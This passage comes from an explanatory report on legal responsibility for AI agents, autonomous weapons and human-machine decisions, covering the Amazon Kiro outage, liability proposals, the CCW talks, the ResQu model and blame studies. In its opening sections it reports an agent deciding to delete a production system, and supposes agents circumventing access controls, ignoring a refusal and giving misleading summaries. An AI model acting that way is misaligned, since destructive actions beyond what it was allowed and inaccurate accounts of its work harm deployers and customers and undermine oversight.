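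The two accounts conflict less than the correction suggests. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, reports that Kiro's changes normally needed sign-off from two people, but that Kiro had its operator's permissions and a human error gave it more access than expected. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action. Amazon does not explain why that default did not prevent the outage. A person may therefore have made the deletion possible while the agent chose it.

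As Amazon says, an ordinary script with the same permissions could have deleted the system, but only if somebody had written or run a command to do so. An agent can decide to delete a system by itself while pursuing a different goal. Excessive permissions are therefore more dangerous when given to an agent than to a script, and "user error" is only part of the cause.

It is also unclear how much of the error belonged to an individual engineer. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools had operator-level permissions without mandatory peer review. Amazon told CRN that it afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. If one misconfigured role was enough to remove every check, the company's last protection was a single employee not making a mistake. Elish's moral crumple zone fits this case fairly well,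 since blaming the user protects the tool's reputation.

Calling the outage "user error" makes little difference to Amazon's own liability, because Amazon built the tool, ran the system and employed the engineers. The label could matter a great deal to other companies that use Kiro. If one of them suffered the same outage, "user error" would be an argument for making that company bear the whole loss.

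### Who should bear the risk

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, proposes moving liability towards developers as users lose control. It sorts agents into five levels. Users would keep most of the liability at Levels 1 and 2, where agents do narrow tasks under close oversight. Responsibility would start to shift at Levels 3 and 4, and developers would bear more of it at Level 5, where agents decide and act with minimal human involvement. Courts would use the levels to judge what care each party should have taken, and strict liability might be appropriate at the highest level. Insurers could compensate victims first, as in Britain's scheme for self-driving cars.

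The main argument for holding developers liable is that they can prevent failures that users cannot. A company that buys an agent cannot retrain it to stop circumventing access controls, and may not learn that it does this until something goes wrong. Liability also gives developers a reason to build better logs, overrides and approval steps.

Interface models the proposal on Britain's law for automated vehicles, but the comparison is weaker than Interface suggests. Britain rejected graded levels, and its immunity applies only in authorised cars. Interface acknowledges that agents have no comparable authorisation. A user therefore has no official assurance that an agent is safe to leave alone. The same agent may also be at Level 2 in one company and Level 5 in another, depending on its permissions.

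Interface also warns of moral hazard. If less control always meant less liability, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. The policy brief therefore argues that users should remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it.

The alternative is to leave the main duties with the organisation that delegated the task. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from the choice to let an agent act without prior human review. The organisation would have to define the agent's authority in advance and allocate responsibility explicitly where several parties are involved. Above certain thresholds, a person would need enough information, authority and time to stop an action before it caused harm.

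Holding the deployer liable is practical because the deployer decides whether an agent gets a credential for the live system, and the victim usually knows who the deployer is. The deployer also benefits from the agent's work, so it is reasonable for it to bear some of the risk. But a small business that deploys an agent cannot inspect the model's training or negotiate a large provider's terms. If the deployer is always liable, the provider has less reason to fix a fault that affects thousands of customers.

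The deletion of the clinics' data is a better test of the proposals than the Medicare breach or the Amazon outage, because in those two cases the same company developed and deployed the agent. The employer chose the excessive credential, while a misleading summary or an ignored refusal would be the provider's failure. Assigning a single level of autonomy to the whole agent would not separate these failures, but Wu and colleagues' framework could help, because it traces who controlled each necessary step.

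The fairest arrangement is probably for the deployer to compensate the victim first and then recover from the provider the part of the loss the provider could have prevented. This protects victims without requiring them to investigate how an agent works. It also gives both companies a reason to be careful, but only if the provider's share is more than nominal. If liability were capped at a year's fees, the provider in the example would pay at most $36,000 of a $600,000 loss, even if its software had ignored the engineer's refusal. Making providers bear their share would therefore require limits on such caps, at least for failures the deployer could not have prevented.

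## Commanders and autonomous weapons

A commander who releases a weapon that finds its own targets decides in advance how it can use lethal force, without knowing every step it will take. A company makes a similar decision when it gives a software agent a credential. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, says that no treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons and that they are not unlawful in principle. But anyone who uses them must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight.

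Suppose a commander learns at 06:00 that enemy tanks are hiding in a valley. The road through it normally carries little civilian traffic. The commander releases an armed drone that will circle for two hours and attack any armoured vehicle it recognises. At 07:20, farmers fleeing the fighting drive along the road on tractors with metal trailers. The drone classifies one tractor as an armoured vehicle and destroys it, killing six people.

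### What the commander has to decide, and when

The rule of distinction allows armed forces to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precautions requires armed forces to take feasible steps to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

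The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires "those who plan or decide upon" an attack to take the main precautions. In the valley, those people are the commander and any staff who planned the mission. They would assess a particular tank shortly before firing an ordinary missile, but with the drone they have to make the assessment at 06:00 for every vehicle that might enter the valley before 08:00.

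The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so the deaths do not in themselves prove a violation. If the commander had good reason to expect an empty road and the drone had performed well in tests, the decision at 06:00 may have been lawful. But the commander's duty to call off the attack continues after launch. If a scout reports the farmers at 07:10 and the commander can recall the drone, the commander must do so. If the drone cannot receive a recall signal, the legal question is whether it was reasonable at 06:00 to release a weapon that nobody could stop for two hours.

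How many assessments a mission needs depends on what counts as one attack. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody arguably has to assess each target. If the whole two-hour mission is one attack, a single assessment can cover it, but that argument becomes less credible as the area and the time grow. The Protocol already prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* shows that diplomats have not settled the point. The chairman of the United Nations talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

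The German paper accepts that commanders can do some of the weighing in advance, but it raises legal and ethical problems with judgments that depend on the situation at the moment of the strike, especially complex ones such as proportionality.

### War crimes by the operator or commander

A prosecutor could charge the operator who configured the drone, or the commander who released it, with a war crime of their own. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An operator who set the drone to attack tractors would be as guilty as one who fired at the farmers with a rifle.

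The commander in the valley meant to hit tanks, but may still have been reckless if they knew of a serious risk that the drone would confuse tractors with tanks and released it anyway. Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of directing an attack at civilians. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. ICC judges have generally required intent, or knowledge that the result was virtually certain. A commander who was merely careless would not be guilty of this crime under either approach, although the military could still discipline them.

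### Why a machine is not a subordinate

Commanders can also be criminally liable for crimes they did not order. Under the ICC statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, so this rule appeals to people who want someone held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

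Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. The drone has no intent or knowledge, so the strike on the tractor is not a crime by the drone that the commander could have failed to prevent. The duty to punish does not fit either, because a commander can withdraw or reprogram a drone but cannot court-martial it. Command responsibility still covers crimes by the people who work with the weapon. If an operator deliberately aims it at a village and the commander ignores reports of this, the commander can be liable for the operator's crime.

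Stretching the doctrine to hold commanders responsible for machine faults they could not control would also remove one of its safeguards. A civilian pilot in command is responsible for a flight because of their position, whereas a military commander is responsible only if they had effective control and failed to take measures within their power. In 2018, the ICC's appeals chamber acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. It did so partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country. By the same reasoning, a commander who could not have detected or corrected a fault in the drone's software would have a strong defence even if a machine counted as a subordinate.

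### The responsibility of the state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when no individual is guilty of anything. A claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breached one of its international obligations. The state can be responsible even though the drone has no mind, because the soldiers who acquired, configured and released it act for the state. If the army had skipped tests that would have shown the drone mistaking tractors for tanks, the state could be in breach of its duty to take precautions, even though each officer had relied in good faith on someone else.

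This still requires a breach, although it doesn't require finding a guilty person. If the army tested the drone properly and the commander acted reasonably, the six deaths may be a lawful accident for which nobody owes anything.

Victims also have difficulty enforcing such claims. Their own government usually has to take up the case, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice confirmed that states are immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts over the wartime conduct of their armed forces. Some governments pay without accepting liability. For example, after the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

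### McFarland on who controls the weapon

The Australian legal scholar Tim McFarland has argued since the mid-2010s that autonomy changes how people control a weapon but does not remove that control. When an operator aims a gun, their choices determine where it fires. With an autonomous weapon, developers write many of those choices into the software before the mission, and the people who configure the weapon make the rest. Control therefore shifts from the soldier in the field towards the people who develop and configure the weapon.

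Something similar happened with a less autonomous system on 23 March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria covered missiles in use around the world and should have been narrower, based on the threat from Iraq. Whoever set the criteria had a large influence on what the soldiers fired at.

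Developers of autonomous weapons are hard to hold criminally liable. In 2014, McFarland and Tim McCormack examined developers' liability for war crimes and identified timing as one of the main obstacles. A war crime has to take place in connection with an armed conflict, and a programmer may have finished work years before the conflict began.

McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), works out how much ability to intervene the law requires. No treaty specifies an amount, so McFarland derives it from duties that people already have:

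1. The duties of humanitarian law rest on people, including those who plan an attack and those who carry it out.
2. These people must keep the practical ability to meet their duties when the weapon operates autonomously.
3. That ability requires enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough power to change the behaviour as circumstances require.
4. The legal minimum is therefore whatever information and power these people need to meet their own duties in that operation.

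This resembles Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, but here the responsibility is fixed, so the ability has to rise to match it. The ability required depends on the mission. McFarland points out that armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer in flight, and leave mines in place for long periods without direct supervision. A weapon that searches for warships in an empty sea may need no intervention after launch, while one that searches a valley with a road may need a video link and a working recall signal.

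McFarland treats the minimum as managing risk. The responsible person has to watch for developments that make a violation unacceptably likely and be able to respond. Autonomous weapons add risks such as software that fails in conditions its developers did not plan for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop. The approach gives commanders something to check before a mission, but it does not define an acceptable risk, so two armies could apply it honestly and reach very different answers.

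### "Meaningful human control" and the American standard

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A few months later, the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Several governments took up the phrase in May 2014, at the first meeting on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon.

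| | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control" |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Internal policy of one country's defence department | A proposed international requirement |
| What people must do | Exercise judgment about using force | Control the weapon or the attack, on most versions |
| How much is enough | Depends on the weapon and the situation | Disputed, but enough to be more than a formality |
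| The drone in the valley | The decision at 06:00 could be sufficient | Many supporters would also require a tight limit on area and time, or a way to intervene at 07:20 |

The United States told the UN talks in 2018 that judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. On this view, an automatic system may even improve human judgment if it carries out a commander's intention more accurately than a soldier could. The 2023 edition of the US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

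The two standards are closer than they sound, because some supporters of meaningful human control do not require a human to approve each strike. Under the tracking and tracing conditions, designers and legislators can supply part of the control. The clearer difference is that the "appropriate" standard lets the department that wants to use the weapon decide how much humans are involved.

### Where the UN talks stand

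A group of government experts met under the CCW for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator.

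The chairman explained before the adoption that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group that the attackers have themselves identified. The drone in the valley falls within the description because it chooses among all armoured vehicles, but a weapon sent against one tank formation chosen by the commander might not.

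Aurel Sari argues in *EJIL: Talk!* that when a weapon is connected to a network of sensors, people may not know in advance which equipment is part of the weapon, because the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it can change from one strike to the next. This would also make it harder to say whose work a legal review should examine.

Several safeguards were removed at the last session. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), published in the Korean magazine 한겨레21, compared the final report with the chairman's draft of June 2026. The table lists provisions it found missing and what each could have meant for a commander.

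| Provision in the June draft | Possible effect on the drone mission |
|---|---|
| States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the weapon's operation sufficiently | The commander would have test results before launch, and investigators would have records afterwards |
| No use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | No launch if nobody could say how the drone would treat tractors |
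| No substantial change to targets or mission settings without human action or approval | The drone could not widen its own search |
| A limit on the number of engagements | The drone might have to stop after one or two strikes |
| A new review after changes to how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets | A software update would need checking before the next mission |

In the report, "human judgement and control" also became "control and human judgement". In 2025, Pakistan had defined judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable, and control as being able to act on that decision, for example by stopping an attack. According to 한겨레21, Pakistan and Portugal wanted to keep the original order because the new one could suggest control without human involvement. This small change in wording affects whether a person must be able to stop the drone or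 must only think about the mission beforehand.

Even the weaker text is not binding. According to the United Nations' record, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records Austria's regret that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still describes the report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

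The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among those opposed, and that the convention's consensus rule allowed them to block it, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument, and will then decide whether to make it binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

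### Whether answering for the launch is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It agreed that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. This position originated in military interests, but it also has legal support. A commander who releases a weapon without understanding it, or when its effects cannot be controlled, may already breach the duty of precautions or the ban on indiscriminate attacks. An identifiable person still decides to launch the weapon, and commanders have long been held responsible for weapons they could not recall.

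*Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, replies that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. In the valley, the commander did not choose the tractor and may have had no way to know that the drone would choose it. A court could acquit the commander and leave a responsibility gap, or an army could discipline them for a software fault and make them a moral crumple zone.

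A commander who cannot foresee a particular strike may still be able to foresee the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that tests show the drone mistaking one civilian vehicle in 200 for an armoured one, and that the commander expects 40 civilian vehicles in two hours. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (199/200)⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

With 400 vehicles, the risk would be about 87%. The commander can weigh the risk against the value of destroying the tanks, and can reduce it by shortening the search. If the drone searches for only 20 minutes, about seven vehicles pass and the risk falls to roughly 3%. The commander therefore bears substantial responsibility for the launch, because they had both the information and the means to reduce the danger.

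The calculation fails if the army has no reliable error rate. A test range may not include tractors with metal trailers, and if one confuses the software, the next 10 probably will too, so the mistakes are not independent. Without a reliable rate, a commander has to guess the risk and answer for the result. They should refuse to launch near a road, but a junior officer under orders may not feel able to, and the people who approved the drone without better tests had more control over the outcome.

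The missing provisions on predictability and anticipated effects addressed this problem. The United States objected that the rule against unpredictable effects repeated another provision, while Austria thought the rule fully reflected existing law. Israel disagreed about what that law requires, arguing, according to 한겨레21, that commanders need only make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information they have, and that lawful use does not depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. If governments disagree about whether a commander must be able to anticipate what the weapon will do, existing law guides commanders less than its defenders claim.

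The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits that would depend less on the commander's estimate. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The use of a tank is unlikely to change between launch and impact, whereas a bus that soldiers used yesterday may be carrying civilians today. The drone in the valley would formally satisfy this restriction, since its operators had set it to attack only armoured vehicles. It would still have hit the tractor, so the army would also need to test whether the drone could distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle.

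## Measuring the human's contribution and the blame they receive

An operator who authorises a strike on a drone's recommendation has a formal role in the strike, but may have little influence on what the drone hits. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to quantify that influence. Psychologists have studied how much people blame a human who shares a task with a machine.

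### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018) score a person's causal responsibility from 0 to 1 in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The score is the share of the uncertainty about an outcome that remains after accounting for everything the automation did.

They measure uncertainty by its entropy, in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. If *p* is the probability of each possible result, the formula is

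H = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is easier to predict than a fair one, and its entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits. Conditional entropy, written H(Z | Y), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once someone knows Y. The full definition of the score is

responsibility = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the human and the machine carry out together. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. For a simple alarm Y, after which the human makes the final choice X, Douer and Meyer shorten this to

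responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Suppose an alarm sounds half the time, and an operator is supposed to stop a production line whenever it does. An operator who always obeys scores 0, because the alarm fully determines what they do. A second operator departs from the alarm at random in 10% of cases. They still stop the line half the time, so H(X) is one bit. Once we know whether the alarm sounded, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain about what this operator will do, the same as for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Their score is therefore 0.469 / 1, or about 0.47.

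The full definition gives the same result here, because random departures are independent of the machine's measurements. The results differ if the operator departs for a reason that the machine also records. For example, the operator might override the machine in exactly the 10% of cases where it shows low confidence. The short formula still gives 0.47, but the full one gives 0, because the machine's own data determine what the operator will do.

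The example also shows a weakness in the score, since random overrides raise it without improving anything. The table uses the short formula and assumes that the alarm is right 95% of the time, whether or not it sounds.

| Operator | Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys the alarm | 0 | 95% |
| Departs from it at random in 10% of cases | 0.47 | 86% |
| Departs from it only when it is wrong | 0.29 | 100% |
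| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 5% |

The perfect operator scores lower than the one who overrides at random. The operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, although this makes almost every decision wrong. The score therefore measures how poorly the machine's output predicts the action, not whether the human helped or could have changed the outcome. It is also easily mistaken for the share of decisions the human changes, but the perfect operator changes only 5% of them and scores 29%.

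Douer and Meyer's own calculations for alarm systems exclude some of these operators by assuming a rational person who knows how reliable the automation is. The calculations also assume that the person and the machine observe different, uncorrelated features of the situation, that their performance stays stable, and that decision time doesn't matter. A tired driver with two seconds to react violates the last two assumptions.

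Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a human makes the final decision on every strike. In their example, one object in five is a target. They measure the ability to tell the two apart by the distance, in standard deviations, between typical readings for targets and non-targets. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human by this measure, the human's score falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, the score is close to 0. The score is the same whether the human must approve each strike or can only veto it. A rule that a person must authorise every strike therefore does not guarantee that the person has much effect on what the weapon hits.

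The score rises again when the human and the designers have different priorities, because a rational person relies less on advice based on somebody else's priorities. Even with a machine three times as good, the score reaches 40–50% if the human's threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's.

### The operator in the dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk tanks, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the tank is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator flushes that tank, the milk is ruined.

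An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could judge a tank's state correctly 90% of the time without the sensor, mostly by remembering when they had last filled it. Suppose an alert arrives and the operator believes the tank still contains milk. The tank is nevertheless empty with a probability of 99.775%. Flushing a tank that contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while walking over to check an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. The expected costs are

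flush at once: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels

check first: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

A rational operator should therefore obey every alert, even those they doubt. The alert then fully determines the action, so the operator's causal responsibility is zero.

The researchers described three incidents to five people at the factory: an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. The operator considered the control-room worker's conduct mostly right in every case, while the others judged it more harshly.

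| What the control-room worker did | Loss | Colleagues who held the worker responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed a false alert for a full tank | 10,000 shekels | All four, fully or nearly so |
| Obeyed a false alert for a partly filled tank | 2,000 shekels | The production worker fully, the other three partly |
| Doubted a correct alert and went to check | 750 shekels | The supervisor, the production worker and the financial officer |

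Three of the four colleagues blamed the worker both for obeying an alert and for questioning one. The worker's position resembles that of operators who look wrong in hindsight whether they accept or reject a machine's advice.

However, the colleagues had a point about the first incident. The supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. A call to the supervisor would have shown that the alert was almost certainly false, and would have taken much less time than a 15-minute inspection. The calculation includes only two options, flushing and inspecting. Its score of zero describes the better of these as a general policy, so it doesn't show whether the worker should have called the supervisor that morning. Douer and colleagues also call the five responses anecdotal.

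### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that compared the model's predictions with what people did and how responsible they felt. The participants were students at Tel Aviv University, 60 in the first experiment and 30 in the second. They played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. Each participant judged 100 items with each of two machines. They gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

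The researchers made the task harder for some participants by making good and defective items more alike. The weaker machine was right 69% of the time and the stronger one 87%. In the second experiment, all participants had the harder task, and one of the machines hardly ever missed a defect but raised many false alarms.

| Participant and machine | Theoretical score | Measured score | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
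|---|---|---|---|
| Weak participant, weak machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak participant, strong machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong participant, weak machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong participant, strong machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: weak participant, strong machine | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: weak participant, strong machine with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

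The predictions were mostly close. The clear exception in both experiments was weak participants paired with a strong machine, who overestimated their own ability and overrode the machine too often. In the first experiment they performed worse than the machine would have alone, so their higher score reflected a harmful contribution. The weakness in the arithmetic example also appears with real people.

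Participants felt less responsible when they contributed less, but their opinion of the machine influenced how responsible they felt more than their actual contribution did. They rated another person in the same position much as they rated themselves, which suggests that the harsh judgments at the dairy do not come from a general tendency to blame others more. The dairy staff judged a colleague after an expensive loss, while the laboratory participants had only points and a small prize at stake. Most of the students were also engineers, who may find it easier to judge how reliable a machine is.

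### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge fictional crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first, and either could be a human or a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports almost 5,000 respondents. The 2020 paper's main analysis covers 3,932 of them, in five studies.

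In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Respondents blamed the driver who made the mistake, with no reliable difference between human and machine. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Both were at fault, and respondents blamed the human more than the machine.

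| Study | Respondents | What they read | Extra blame for the human, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A dilemma between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

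The difference arose because people blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a human. In the first study, a machine that drove towards the pedestrian received 68 points of blame if another machine was monitoring it and 57 if a human was, although it did exactly the same thing in both cases. This does not seem to be because respondents expected less of the machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that respondents rated the human and the machine as equally competent.

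Awad and colleagues conclude that juries will tend to be lenient toward manufacturers, and that national safety rules may have to compensate for this leniency. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people blamed crashes on drivers. Carmakers designed cars to protect people in a crash only after legislation forced them to.

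The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size gives weaker support to the prediction about juries. Converting the ratings into shares that add up to 100% gives the human about 56% in the first study and 51% in the representative one. A jury that divided fault 51 to 49 would still assign almost half of it to the manufacturer. The Florida jury assigned George McGee a much larger share, 67%, but it had also heard about his speeding and his phone. Respondents in the studies judged short fictional stories without hearing from lawyers or experts or deliberating with other jurors.

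By contrast, the more recent *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that participants blamed whichever party had violated a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally. Its three studies had 628 participants and used cases from driving, medicine and the military. In the third study, more blame for one party meant less for the other, regardless of which was the human. These results agree with Awad's finding for crashes in which only one driver makes a mistake. They do not clearly conflict with the finding for shared mistakes, because the human and the machine acted independently in these studies, whereas in Awad's the second driver had to monitor the main driver and intervene. The human's extra blame may therefore depend on one party supervising the other, perhaps because people assume that the human was ultimately in charge.

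### Drivers who could hardly intervene

None of these experiments on blame examined how much the driver could have done. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take this into account. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks.

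Each participant read one of five stories. In each, a car had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and prompted the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. In one story, Robyn had been watching the road. In the other four, Robyn had been distracted for a short or a long time. The distraction was either deliberate (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or unintentional (thinking about dinner or a holiday).

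Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame Robyn less for the crash. Mind-wandering did not reduce blame any more than listening to a podcast did. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than Robyn, and its manufacturer about 56 points less. They did not put less blame on drivers they considered less able to intervene, or shift any of that blame to the manufacturer.

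Their written reasons help explain this. Many argued that Robyn had chosen to use the car, should have known from the manual what it required, and had failed to supervise it. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or need time to react blamed the driver less. Most participants had little experience with such cars (137 had never driven one and 64 did so rarely).

Beckers and colleagues describe a mismatch between blame and ability, citing the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. The result is strongest for the driver whose mind wandered, because people don't choose to daydream. For the driver who read the news, participants could reasonably trace the inability to an earlier choice, as with a drunk driver.

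The design also helps explain why the gap between driver and manufacturer is much larger than Awad's. The car in these stories detected its limit and requested help, so participants may have thought it had worked as intended and that only Robyn had made a mistake. They were not told how quickly drivers can respond or how supervision affects attention. It is not yet known whether that information would change their judgements.

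### What a court could do with the numbers

A ResQu score is an average over many possible situations. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that it does not evaluate a single past event, but a court usually has to evaluate one. A score of 12% would not mean that the operator owes 12% of the damages, or that there is a 12% chance they caused the harm.

Using a driver's measured score to reduce their liability would also reward carelessness. Someone who reads messages and never touches the brake scores 0, because they leave every decision to the car, while a careful driver who steps in when the car misses a hazard scores higher. The theoretical score is a better guide for a court because it describes what a rational person could have contributed, but it would have to account for reaction time and fatigue before a court could use it.

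Courts could make better use of the score when a company relies on human oversight as a safeguard. Suppose a bank argues that its staff, not its software, decide on loans. If its records show that the software's recommendation predicts nearly every decision, the score will be close to 0. A score that low would support a claim that the human involvement was not meaningful, but agreement alone would not prove it, as with SCHUFA's scores. The court would also need to know what else the staff looked at and how long they had. The calculation requires records of many decisions, which the company usually holds.

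Douer and Meyer describe an alternative from earlier research that scores whether a person's action made a difference in a single event. The score is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that action would have decided the outcome. Suppose a crash would not have happened if either the driver or the car had braked. Each failure made a difference, so N is 0 and both score 1. If two errors would each have been enough to cause a crash, N is 1 and each scores ½. This is closer to the usual legal test of causation, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. But a momentary lapse and a defect that a company had known about for years both score 1 if both were necessary, so a jury would still have to compare the faults.

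The experiments on blame could also help courts. A manufacturer's lawyer can expect jurors to focus on the driver's choice to use the system, and an injured driver's lawyer may need an expert to explain why supervising the system is hard. A judge could instruct the jury to consider separately what the driver and the manufacturer could have done. As with the mock juries in medical cases, it is uncertain how far the results apply to real trials.

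### A small contribution can still be a serious fault

A low causal score does not always mean low legal responsibility, because the score depends on which of the person's decisions is measured. Suppose a driver switches on a driving system meant for motorways on a winding country road, knowing that the manual forbids this. The car then steers itself into a tree before anyone could react. The driver's score for the steering is 0, but the crash would not have happened if they had left the system off. A court can find that switching it on was negligent, since the driver had the information and time to decide otherwise. The commander who releases a drone for two hours is in a similar position, because they have a great deal of influence over whether any strikes happen, even though they have little over each one.

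The law also holds people responsible for doing nothing when they had a duty to act. A supervising driver who sees a lorry ahead and does not brake has added nothing to the car's behaviour, but had a duty to brake. An employer can owe damages under vicarious liability without having contributed to the accident. These forms of responsibility depend on duties and relationships, which entropy does not measure.

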